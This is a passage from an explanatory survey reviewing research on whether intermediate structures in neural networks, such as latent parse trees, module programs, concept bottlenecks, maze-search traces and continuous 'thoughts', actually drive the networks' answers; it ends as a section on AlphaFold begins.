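Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017) rebuilt two latent tree learning models in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?* ST-Gumbel scores every pair of neighbouring words or phrases, merges the best pair and repeats. RL-SPINN reads from left to right and decides at each step whether to take in another word or merge the last two phrases. The task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each model had a counterpart with the same design that learned to parse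 from standard trees. In the table, agreement is the percentage of word groups that two trees share, averaged over five training runs. Accuracy comes from the best run.

| Network | Task accuracy (%) | Agreement with standard parses | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-Gumbel | 69.5 | 23.7 | 49.9 |
| Its counterpart, trained to parse | 68.1 | 70.5 | 73.2 |
| RL-SPINN | 67.3 | 18.8 | 92.7 |
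| Its counterpart, trained to parse | 66.9 | 70.2 | 71.5 |
| Random trees | 68.0 | 27.0 | 32.6 |
| Balanced trees | 68.2 | 21.3 | 100 |
| No tree, words in order | 69.1 | – | – |

Both latent tree models agreed with standard parses less often than random trees did. RL-SPINN was consistent, but only because it nearly always merged the first two words, then added the third, then the fourth, which is roughly what a network without a tree does. ST-Gumbel built more varied trees, and they differed a lot between runs whose accuracy was about the same. Here is how it treated one sentence, with only the groups in dispute bracketed:

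- Standard parse: we briefly discussed [the Nazi angle]
- ST-Gumbel: [we briefly] [discussed the] Nazi angle

Unlike "discussed the", the phrase "the Nazi angle" has a meaning of its own and can be replaced by "it". ST-Gumbel's parses did show some regular patterns. It joined the first two words in 77.4% of sentences, whatever they were, and about two thirds of the time it attached a negation to the next word, a grouping that is sometimes correct.

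Williams and colleagues suggest that ST-Gumbel benefits from shallow trees. A word in its trees went through 4.1 merges on average, compared with 5.7 in standard parses, so less of the word's content may be lost. But balanced trees, which are slightly shallower still, scored lower, and the team admits it has no fully satisfying explanation.

There may be little to explain, though. Random trees scored only 0.2 points below trees from a conventional parser (68.2%), and the network without trees came within half a point of ST-Gumbel. One reason is that the tree-based networks had an initial layer that passed information between neighbouring words in both directions, so each word carried some context before merging began. Without this layer, random trees scored 66.2%, the parser's trees 67.6% and ST-Gumbel 67.5%, although ST-Gumbel still beat the parser's trees on an older, easier set of sentences.

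The two counterparts show that a network can learn to build approximately the intended trees if its training includes them, although this training did not make the networks more accurate. In all these networks, later computation uses the tree, since the tree fixes the order of merging, but the latent trees do not capture grammar.

### Modules that do each other's work

A neural module network turns a sentence into a small program and runs it, using a separate piece of network for each kind of step. "All the dogs are black" becomes

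`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

The image comes with candidate boxes around objects. The `find` module should give a high probability to each box that contains a dog, `filter` should keep the boxes with black dogs, and `count` should turn the probabilities into a number. This design is appealing because the program seems to show the network's reasoning.

Developers had mostly looked at a few examples to check whether networks used their modules as intended. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, using networks that judged whether a sentence correctly described a pair of photographs. For 536 examples, annotators drew the boxes that each module should select. The networks received correct programs, so errors in translating sentences into programs could not lower the modules'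 scores. A module scored 1 if it selected exactly the right boxes, but the best possible average was 0.89 because the candidate boxes didn't always fit the objects.

With a flexible `count` module, the network was right 71.2% of the time, and its modules scored 0.11. A similar network without modules was right 71.7% of the time.

There were two main reasons. The flexible `count` module received the image features as well as the probabilities, so it could find the objects itself. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes and `count` still returned the correct answer, three. Also, an earlier part of the network had already mixed information from the rest of the sentence into the numbers the modules received for each word. If the numbers for "dogs" include some information about "black", `find` can select only the black dogs, leaving nothing for `filter` to remove.

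Subramanian and colleagues tried to close both routes, and also trained `find` and `filter` beforehand on images with labelled boxes.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Module score |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible `count` | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| `count` only adds up the probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| `count` also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Same, with the other words hidden from each module | 67.3 | 0.33 |
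| Same, with labelled boxes instead | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Same, with both | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The match improved fourfold and accuracy fell by 2.5 points, but the match was still only about half of what was possible. Some of the remaining gap comes from rare objects and from things that are hard to put a box around, such as grass. `find[dogs]` scored 0.71, while `find[safety pin]` scored 0.05. The score is also a limited test of the account, because it compares outputs with human annotations and doesn't show how the answer depends on those outputs. Testing that would require swapping the output of `find` between images and checking whether the count changes to match.

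In a version that answers questions about written passages, labels for the numbers and dates that two modules should pick out reduced the mismatch between the modules' intended and actual behavior from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better). The answers also improved slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7 out of 100. Some networks had a shortcut, a module that could read the answer straight from the passage. Removing it reduced the mismatch from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered performance by 2.7 points, evidently because the shortcut answered some questions that the named steps could not.

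### Named concepts and what else their scores carry

A concept bottleneck model predicts named features and then predicts the label from them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) applied the design to grading arthritis in knee X-rays. One network gives the X-ray a score for each concept, such as "bone spurs", and a second network, the label predictor, turns the scores into a grade. The model's error was comparable to that of ordinary networks. The label predictor receives only the scores, which suggests that the model grades the knee by the named concepts and that a doctor who corrects a wrong score will improve the grade.

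There are three ways to train such a model. Joint training adjusts both networks together to lower

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{concept}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much errors about concepts matter. Sequential training finishes the concept network first and then trains the label predictor on its scores. Independent training gives the label predictor the true concepts instead.

An invented example shows what can go wrong in joint training. Suppose that the only concept is "bone spur" and the label is "severe" or "mild". The two are unrelated, and all four combinations are equally common. The network might learn these scores:

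| X-ray | Score for "bone spur" |
|---|---|
| Spur, severe | 0.9 |
| Spur, mild | 0.7 |
| No spur, severe | 0.3 |
| No spur, mild | 0.1 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. Knowing whether a knee has a spur doesn't help predict its label, but a flexible label predictor can still get every label right by learning that 0.9 and 0.3 mean "severe" and that 0.7 and 0.1 mean "mild". Researchers call this extra information in the scores concept leakage. If a doctor replaces each score with the truth, 1 or 0, the label predictor will probably treat 1 like 0.9 and 0 like 0.1. It will then call every knee with a spur severe and every other knee mild, and label accuracy will drop from 100% to 50%.

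The loss rewards this. With the usual measure of concept error, the scores in the table cost

$$L_{\text{concept}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(-\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.7) \approx 0.231$$

while the label loss can fall to almost zero. Scores of exactly 1 and 0 have no concept loss but leave the label to a coin toss, which costs $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Leakage therefore lowers the total whenever $\lambda$ is below 3. A higher $\lambda$ doesn't settle the matter, because the network can move the scores closer together. With 0.99 and 0.98 for knees with a spur, and 0.02 and 0.01 for the others, leakage pays until $\lambda$ reaches about 46.

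In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues looked for this effect in the X-ray task by giving each model just one of ten concepts. The table shows the error in the predicted grade.

| Training | Error with one concept (range over ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
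| True concepts, no X-ray | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A jointly trained model did nearly as well with one concept as with ten. It did best with a concept whose true value was among the least useful for predicting the grade, a result that the concept's named content can't explain. Independently trained models roughly followed the true concepts, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only one of the three training methods that works as intended. They also found that, even with independent training, the score for a bird's wing pattern responded to the whole bird, though they suspect that the tools they used to map this response may not suit such models.

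Concept scores can contain unintended information even with sequential training, where the concept network never sees the label. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5", using a collection that contained no 4s or 5s, so the true answer was always "no". A second network then used only the two scores to predict whether the digit was odd or even, and it was right 69% of the time instead of the expected 50%. The scores still contained information about which digit it was because they reflect resemblance, and a 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does.

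They also built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, in which the label was "yes" if at least two concepts were "yes". A jointly trained model with only two of the concepts scored 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the true values of those two concepts allow 0.875 at most. Information about the missing concept had leaked into the model's scores for the other two. Giving the model a spare, unlabelled node for the missing concept did not reliably help, because the node often picked up something else. *Concept whitening*, a method that removes correlations between concepts, didn't prevent leakage either.

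### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy can't detect any of this. In one comparison by Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, two models both got about 99% of the concepts and 99% of the labels right. Replacing all the scores with true values cost one of them nothing and the other 30 points of label accuracy. Parisini and colleagues therefore proposed to measure leakage for concept $i$ as

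$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{1}{H(y)}\,\max\big\{I(s_i, y) - I(c_i, y),\; 0\big\}$$

where $c_i$ is the true concept, $s_i$ its score and $y$ the label. $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label. In the bone-spur example, the true concept reveals nothing about the label and the score reveals everything, so the measure is 1. A companion measure does the same for what concept scores reveal about each other. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the CTL score and the accuracy lost through correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so it is a useful warning but not a substitute for trying the corrections. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best that the true concepts allow, which would be 50 points in the example.

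A low leakage score is not enough to show that a network uses its concepts as intended. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one had almost no leakage, meaning extra information in its concept scores (0.0017, against 0.05 to 0.11 for the others), because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

### Remedies, and a defence of leakage

The most direct remedy is to round every score to 1 or 0 and train the label predictor on true concepts. Parisini and colleagues found leakage close to zero in such models, which makes these models the clearest case of a bottleneck that works as intended. However, Mahinpei and colleagues warn that yes-or-no concepts can carry unintended information too. In their tests on handwritten digits, a fairly small set of meaningless yes-or-no concepts revealed a surprising amount about the data. *There Was Never a Bottleneck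 in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds a requirement that each intermediate state be predictable from its own concept. This targets the fault in the example, since knowing that "there is a spur" doesn't determine whether the score should be 0.9 or 0.7.

A strict bottleneck can lose accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. When Parisini and colleagues removed a significant share of the concepts from a bird species identification task, the accuracy of a label predictor given the true values of the rest fell from 100% to 83.6%. Designs that represent each concept by a long list of numbers avoid this loss, but in a way that undermines the claim that they use the concepts as intended. On the same task, one such model kept essentially the same accuracy with up to 90% of the concepts missing.

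Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. He thinks what matters is that a model stays accurate and responds well to corrections, and he proposes a training term that penalises label errors when all the concepts have their true values. He also points out that if important concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain the label either. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts controlled leakage about the label but not leakage between concepts. These are reasonable views about what makes a useful tool, but they don't support the claim that the named concepts account for the accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga's case for leakage depends on those concepts not being enough.

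His remedy is also incomplete, because people seldom correct every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained bird classifiers on sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, correcting all 50 helped slightly on average, but 91.2% of the orders at some point made the predictions worse than they were with no corrections. When Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for any single correction that increases the error, the share of orders that did this fell to 51.4%, the average worst-case harm fell by over 90%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%. They attribute the harm to the label predictor, which they say has learned to rely on particular combinations of scores and leaked information, including errors, while a correction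 changes only one part of the combination.

### What training leaves open

The three designs go wrong because training only partly determines what the intermediate structure represents. For the latent trees and the basic module networks, the loss depended only on the final answer. The loss for concept models includes a term for the concepts, but each concept score can still carry other information. Networks can still learn the intended structure under these conditions, and ordinary networks sometimes develop symbolic structure without being designed to.

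Added supervision helps most when the network has no easier way to reach the answer. In the module network, adding labelled boxes raised the module score from 0.28 to 0.36, and also hiding the surrounding words raised it to 0.47. The concept models had labels for their intermediate states from the start, but they still leaked because their scores could carry information beyond what the labels specified.

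A better match improves performance in some tests but not others. Subramanian and colleagues trained the text version on questions about maximums and "greater than", and tested it on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3, probably because a module that has learned to pick out all the relevant numbers works equally well with a step that takes the smallest, while one that has learned to pick out only the largest does not. In three tests on the photographs with longer or unfamiliar programs, however, the network with the least faithful modules tended to do best.

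## Do a model's reasoning steps do the work ascribed to them?

Language models solve many hard problems more often when they write out steps before the answer, a practice called chain of thought. The common account is that the model reasons through these steps, working out part of the problem, writing down the result and building on it, as a person does on paper. DeepSeek, which trained its R1 model to write long chains of thought, pointed to the word "aha" in the model's output as a sign of sudden insight. Other researchers credit the gains to habits they see in the text, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach.

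The gains from reasoning steps are real, but we still need to test whether the steps have the content they appear to have and whether the answer depends on that content. This is hard to test in R1 because its chains run to many pages of ambiguous prose. R1-Zero, a related model, was rewarded for correct answers regardless of its steps, so its training did not directly favour steps that make sense.

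### Mazes with a search algorithm's working

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) chose a task where a program can check every step. They trained transformers with about 380 million weights from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example showed the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm, followed by the path.

A\* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet examined, and a closed list of cells it has finished with. It ranks each open cell $n$ by

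$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the steps that remain, here the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. It repeatedly closes the open cell with the smallest $f$ and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list, until it closes the goal. Suppose the start is (1, 1) and the goal is (3, 2). The neighbour (2, 1) has $g = 1$ and $h = 2$, so $f = 3$, while (1, 0) has $g = 1$ and $h = 4$, so $f = 5$. A\* therefore examines (2, 1) first. The trace records each operation in a line such as `create 2 1 c1 c2`, which gives the cell, its $g$ and its $h$.

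The checker replays a model's trace with its own open and closed lists. It rejects the whole trace at the first illegal operation, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace that leads to a different path from the one in the answer. Any unbroken route to the goal counts as a correct answer, even a long one.

Models trained on correct traces mostly produced valid traces before their correct answers. For a model trained on 500,000 mazes from one generator, Wilson's algorithm, 97.7% of these traces were valid on new mazes of the same type. For a model trained on grids with randomly scattered walls, 81.1% were valid. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that these figures would be 100% if trace and answer were reliably linked. That is a severe standard, because traces can run to thousands of tokens (the words or symbols a model writes) and one wrong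 digit can invalidate the whole trace. One would expect a figure like 97.7% from a model that had nearly learned A\*.

Other results are stronger evidence against the common account. In 8.2% of the Wilson model's responses, the trace was valid under the rules of A\* but the answer gave a different path from the one in the trace. Correct answers also followed valid traces less often on harder mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, it found a path 67.8% of the time, and 87.9% of the traces before correct answers were valid. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, these figures fell to 16.2% and 51.8%, so nearly half of its correct answers came after a faulty trace.

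### Traces from other mazes

The team then trained models on the same mazes and correct paths, but shuffled the traces so that each maze was paired with the A\* trace for a different maze. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes of each type for which the model found a path. Wilson's algorithm, Kruskal's algorithm and depth-first search all make mazes without loops. The Drunkard's Walk makes caves with open chambers.

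| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Scattered walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Scattered walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

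Training on traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10.0% to about 80%, with almost no difference between traces that matched the maze and traces swapped in from other mazes. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. They typically began by closing a cell that wasn't the start or by moving into a wall, and then still gave a correct path.

The lead of 83.3% over 79.9% is small enough to be chance, but the lead on the Drunkard's Walk for models trained on scattered walls (95.4% against 62.1%) is too large to be chance. With different starting weights, the scores were 87.8% and 66.3%, and a different shuffle of the traces gave 92.5%.

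Most of the gain on this task therefore does not require the trace's content to be correct. The model trained on correct traces may still use them, and relying on them might explain its poor results on unfamiliar mazes. Across the five maze types, over a third of the Wilson model's responses contained a malformed line, compared with a tenth for the counterpart trained on swapped traces, and in many cases the models kept writing until they reached the length limit. Such errors will cause a model that depends on its trace to fail, but may not affect one that has learned to ignore it.

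### How an irrelevant trace could help

Valmeekam and colleagues also swapped only some of the traces in a training set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. It was higher when none or all of the traces were swapped. The researchers conclude that traces need to be consistent but don't need to be correct.

Consistency could explain the dip in the middle, because a model trained on a mixture can't distinguish traces worth using from those that aren't. But the dip could also arise because a mixture contains fewer examples of each kind, so the model has fewer examples from which to learn each way of answering. Consistency also doesn't explain why an irrelevant trace is so much better than none, since the training set without traces was perfectly consistent too.

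A long trace gives the model thousands of extra rounds of calculation before it has to answer, which it could use to work on the maze regardless of what it writes. The swapped traces also contain true information about grids in general, such as which cells are neighbours and how distances add up, and learning to predict them may have given the network useful weights. Training a model to write meaningless symbols instead would help to separate these explanations. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that intermediate tokens may act as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can understand them. They call this speculative, and it describes the effect more than it explains it.

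They also trained the models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer, not the trace. The scattered-walls model with correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy on its own type of maze, but the share of its correct answers preceded by valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The Wilson model's traces did not deteriorate like this. The Wilson model with swapped traces reached 99.5% on Wilson mazes, ten points more than the one with correct traces. Models evidently don't need valid steps to earn a reward for answers, and training on that reward can make valid steps less common.

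The picture changes for a model that already has general training. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the traces in plain English. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower task.)

| Fine-tuning | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
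| No traces | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The researchers consider these results largely consistent with the earlier ones, since the model trained on swapped traces did far better than the original Qwen3-8B. But swapped traces led to lower accuracy than fine-tuning on the paths alone on four of the five types. Correct traces added 21 points on depth-first mazes, a gain that swapped traces did not produce. Irrelevant traces worked as well as correct ones for small models trained from scratch, but this experiment gives little reason to extend that finding to pretrained models.

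### Continuous thoughts

Written steps have a cost, because a model must settle on one word at a time. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed this restriction with a method called Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought). At each position, a language model produces a final hidden state $h_t$, a long list of numbers. It normally uses $h_t$ to choose a word $x_{t+1}$ and then takes that word's own list of numbers, $E(x_{t+1})$, as its next input $e_{t+1}$. Coconut skips the choice:

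$$\text{written step: } e_{t+1} = E(x_{t+1}), \qquad \text{continuous thought: } e_{t+1} = h_t$$

After a fixed number of continuous thoughts, the model returns to generating text and gives its answer. Training starts with examples that contain written reasoning steps and replaces those steps with continuous thoughts in stages, from the first step to the last. The loss covers only the remaining text, so it rewards a thought for helping to predict later text but doesn't require the thought to encode the step it replaced.

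Hao and colleagues suggested that the thoughts carry out a breadth-first search, which extends every possible route one step at a time instead of following one route to its end. They designed ProsQA, a logic task with made-up categories, to need this kind of search. For example, the model might be told that every lopp is both a mern and a tusk, that every mern is a quib, and that Ann is a lopp, and then be asked whether Ann is a quib or a zant. A continuous thought could hold both "mern" and "tusk" as the first step, while a written step has to choose one, and "tusk" leads nowhere. As evidence, Hao and colleagues converted thoughts into probabilities for words, as if the model were about to write one, and found intermediate categories among them.

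Coconut's performance on ProsQA is not disputed. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) repeated the training with GPT-2, which scored 98.0% on ProsQA with Coconut, 74.2% with written steps and 76.0% when it answered directly.

### Taking the thoughts away

Between December 2025 and July 2026, five groups or individuals tested whether Coconut's answers depend on its continuous thoughts. The simplest test is to omit the thoughts and ask for the answer directly. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) reports this test for four fine-tuned models on ProsQA. Accuracy stayed at 99.0% for GPT-2 and fell by at most one percentage point for the others. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that fine-tuned models rarely needed any continuous thoughts on ProsQA or PrOntoQA, a similar task, whereas models that write out their reasoning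 steps needed 47% to 98% of them.

The hidden states fit this result. In fine-tuned GPT-2, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that the final answer was the most probable category from the start through every continuous thought. In a model that wrote out its steps, the correct next category was the most probable until the end, when the final answer overtook it. Coconut apparently finds the answer while reading the question and then retains it. It may still search during that reading, but it doesn't search in the continuous thoughts.

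The jump from 76.0% to 98.0% still needs explaining. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that the direct-answer model was trained without the written steps, while Coconut's training included them. They then trained models on the same data to answer in any of three ways (directly, after written steps or after continuous thoughts), and Coconut's advantage over direct answers on ProsQA fell to zero. The written steps had improved the weights during training, much as the outer loop of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model did, and the continuous thoughts added no accuracy at test time.

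In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to explain a chess position in five sections and then choose a move, and replaced the first two sections with four continuous thoughts. He then tried several replacements for these thoughts, and the results show how much the choice of intervention matters. The table shows the percentage of legal moves on 100 positions.

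| Thoughts | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 48 | 58 |
| One fixed vector for every board | 48 | 58 |
| Random noise of normal size | 48 | 60 |
| Removed | 44 | 57 |
| All zeros | 1 | 9 |

Kshirsagar's noise test shows that the network can do without the thoughts' content. If he had tried only zeros, he would have concluded that the thoughts were essential, but the network never received a list of zeros in training. His conclusion that the training's main effect was on the weights agrees with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's. Chess was a weak test of the thoughts, though, because the model still wrote the other three sections in words and found the best move only 9% to 10% of the time, about as often as choosing legal moves at random would. The thoughts may therefore have contained little useful calculation.

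### Models trained from scratch

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues got a very different result when they trained small models from random weights. With two layers, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% without the thoughts. The thoughts also looked more like a parallel search. At each step the correct next category was the most probable, but its wrong neighbours kept a substantial share of the probability, and this pattern moved along the route from one thought to the next. These are the only models in which they report "signs of superposition", by which they mean that one state encodes several possible continuations at once.

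This is the best evidence for Hao and colleagues' account, and it supports a narrower claim than "models trained from scratch search in parallel". A breadth-first search would spread probability over neighbours, but so could uncertainty about which neighbour is right. Nobody changed the probability of one branch to see whether the later thoughts and the answer changed too.

The drop to 13.8% also needs care. ProsQA offers two answers, so a guess between them should score about 50%. In this version of Coconut, training teaches the model to name the first category on the route after one thought, the second after two, and so on. Without any thoughts, the model may simply name something near the beginning of the route. Further runs suggest that 13.8% was unusually low as well. Over three runs of models with about 15 million weights each, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found these average accuracies:

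| Layers | Numbers per hidden state | With thoughts (%) | Without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0 | 30.9 |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8 | 39.7 |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4 | 70.0 |

The deep, narrow models hardly used their thoughts, even though they were also trained from scratch. Depth alone doesn't explain this, because a 12-layer model with 768 numbers per state fell from 91.2% to 34.1%. A thought probably needs to be wide enough to keep several candidates separate.

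Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the failure of pretrained models to their earlier training, which rewards them for settling on one next word. To test this, they gave Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model, inputs that blended several words equally. Its predictions narrowed sharply to a few words in the last layers. This narrowing developed gradually during training and was absent in a copy with random weights. But when they trained a small model first on written steps and then on continuous thoughts, it still spread its probability over several neighbours, so training on next words can't be the whole cause.

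The two groups of models differed in more than their starting point. The small models were trained on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 symbols, using a version of Coconut that never included a complete written solution. Either change could make a shortcut harder to learn. The missing experiment is to fine-tune a pretrained model on the same simplified task with the same version of Coconut.

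### Thoughts about arithmetic

Fine-tuned models do use their thoughts on school arithmetic problems. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) added strong random noise to the thoughts just before the answer. On GSM8K, a collection of such problems, accuracy fell from 34.1% to 3.8% for GPT-2 with Coconut and from 37.0% to 20.6% for a larger model with a billion weights. On ProsQA, GPT-2's accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 89.0%, and the larger model's stayed at 99.4%.

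Dilgren and Wiegreffe could often read a model's intermediate calculations in its thoughts. One of their problems asks how long someone spends on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. When they converted GPT-2's thoughts into words, the top candidates included 30, then 40, then 70, the two products and their sum. They searched for complete solutions like this among the ten most probable words for each thought, and also accepted numbers from the question. In four models, they found a correct solution for 65% to 93% of the problems the model answered correctly, compared with 24% to 36% of those it answered wrongly. They found solutions to unrelated problems at most 8% of the time.

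Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed a number in the question and checked whether the relevant thought changed to the new result. For GPT-2 with Coconut, it did so in all three attempts at every step for 67% of correct answers. This is good evidence that the thoughts carry the results of the steps. They do not claim that the answer depends on those results, because changing the question can affect the answer by other routes. Replacing a thought that carries 30 with one that carries 60, and checking whether the answer rises by 30, would test whether the answer depends on the thought.

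A model can also use Coconut's thoughts without needing them. In the models that could answer directly, with thoughts or with written steps, thoughts came within a point of direct answers even on arithmetic, while written steps beat thoughts by 19 points with GPT-2 and 29 with the larger model. A model trained only on thoughts comes to depend on them, but one with practice at answering directly can do about as well without them.

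Cui and colleagues also used arithmetic to test the breadth-first account. They altered Coconut's training so that the model kept practising the earlier stages, which raised GPT-2's accuracy from 34.1% to 41.1%. They then let it form between one and five thoughts, had it write the rest of the solution 100 times with random variation, and counted the different next steps. For comparison, they used a model whose first steps were written out and fixed.

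| Steps already taken | Different next steps after thoughts | After written steps | Different final answers after thoughts | After written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 28.4 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 3.3 | 25.5 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 21.8 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 17.2 | 2.0 | 17.7 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 1.3 | 15.8 | 1.4 |

A thought evidently leaves more possibilities open than a written step does. Cui and colleagues argue that a real breadth-first search would accumulate possibilities, whereas here the number soon shrinks, as if the model were dropping candidates early. But the measure can't distinguish 16 worked-out candidates from a vague state that allows 16 guesses. After five thoughts, at least one of the 100 attempts was right for 69.1% of problems, compared with 44.1% after written steps, but the most common answer was right less often (39.4% against 43.6%).

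### Tying thoughts to written steps

Developers can also train each thought to match a specific target. CoLaR, which Cui and colleagues compared with Coconut, trains each thought to match the average of about five consecutive tokens of the written solution. It was the only method that depended on its thoughts for both tasks. With the larger model, noise reduced CoLaR's score on ProsQA from 98.2% to 60.9%, and without thoughts it did little better than guessing.

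They conclude that close supervision of the thoughts discourages shortcuts but leaves less room for alternatives. Their results only loosely support this. SIM-CoT, another closely supervised method, requires that a decoder can recover each written step from its thought, yet noise lowered its ProsQA accuracy only from 100% to 97.6%. As in the concept models, an intermediate state can match its label while the network reaches the answer another way. CoLaR did allow the fewest alternative answers with GPT-2, but with the larger model it allowed slightly more than CODI, a more loosely supervised method. CoLaR was also much less accurate on arithmetic than SIM-CoT or CODI, at 25.2% compared with about 56%.

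### Written steps that change the answer

The clearest evidence that reasoning steps can matter comes from written steps. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped these steps between questions during a run. They tested models with seven or eight billion weights on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The table gives accuracy before and after the swap.

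| Model | Written steps | After swap | Continuous thoughts | After swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8 | 43.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2 | 25.3 | 39.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 | 37.3 | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.4 | 71.0 |

Swapping written steps changed between 53% and 75% of the answers, and the accuracy of two models fell to about chance for four options. Swapping continuous thoughts changed 8% to 23% of the answers and hardly affected accuracy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Coconut because Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on logic puzzles, not exam questions, so the models may never have learned to encode anything useful about exam questions in their continuous thoughts. The result for written steps also has a weakness, because if the borrowed text ends by naming an option, a model can copy it without following the argument.

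Cui and colleagues report an even larger effect for written steps, but it is harder to interpret. Adding noise to the last written token before the answer reduced accuracy to between 0% and 0.4%, even on ProsQA, where guessing should be right half the time. The noise was over 100 times as large as the average continuous thought. A score near zero also suggests that the models stopped giving recognisable answers.

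None of these tests shows which written step an answer depends on. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) study this question for language models in *Thought Anchors*, and Valmeekam and colleagues cite this work when they acknowledge that traces may help explain the gains mechanistically. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's early-stopping test gives a partial answer, since it removes whole steps from the end. On both arithmetic and logic, models that write their steps often changed their answers when the later steps were missing.

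These results are consistent with the maze experiment. Zhang and colleagues took models whose own steps were about the question and gave them irrelevant steps only after training. Valmeekam and colleagues gave their models irrelevant steps throughout training, which discouraged the models from relying on them. A model can come to depend on its steps if, during training, they help it predict the answer and it has no easier way to predict it. Fine-tuned models had an easier way on ProsQA but mostly not on arithmetic.

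## What explains AlphaFold's accuracy?

Unlike Coconut, which rests on one idea about one kind of intermediate state, AlphaFold combines dozens of ideas to predict the shapes of proteins. The best-known explanation of its success focuses on one of them. AlphaFold's lead developer says this explanation is wrong, and his figures mostly support him.

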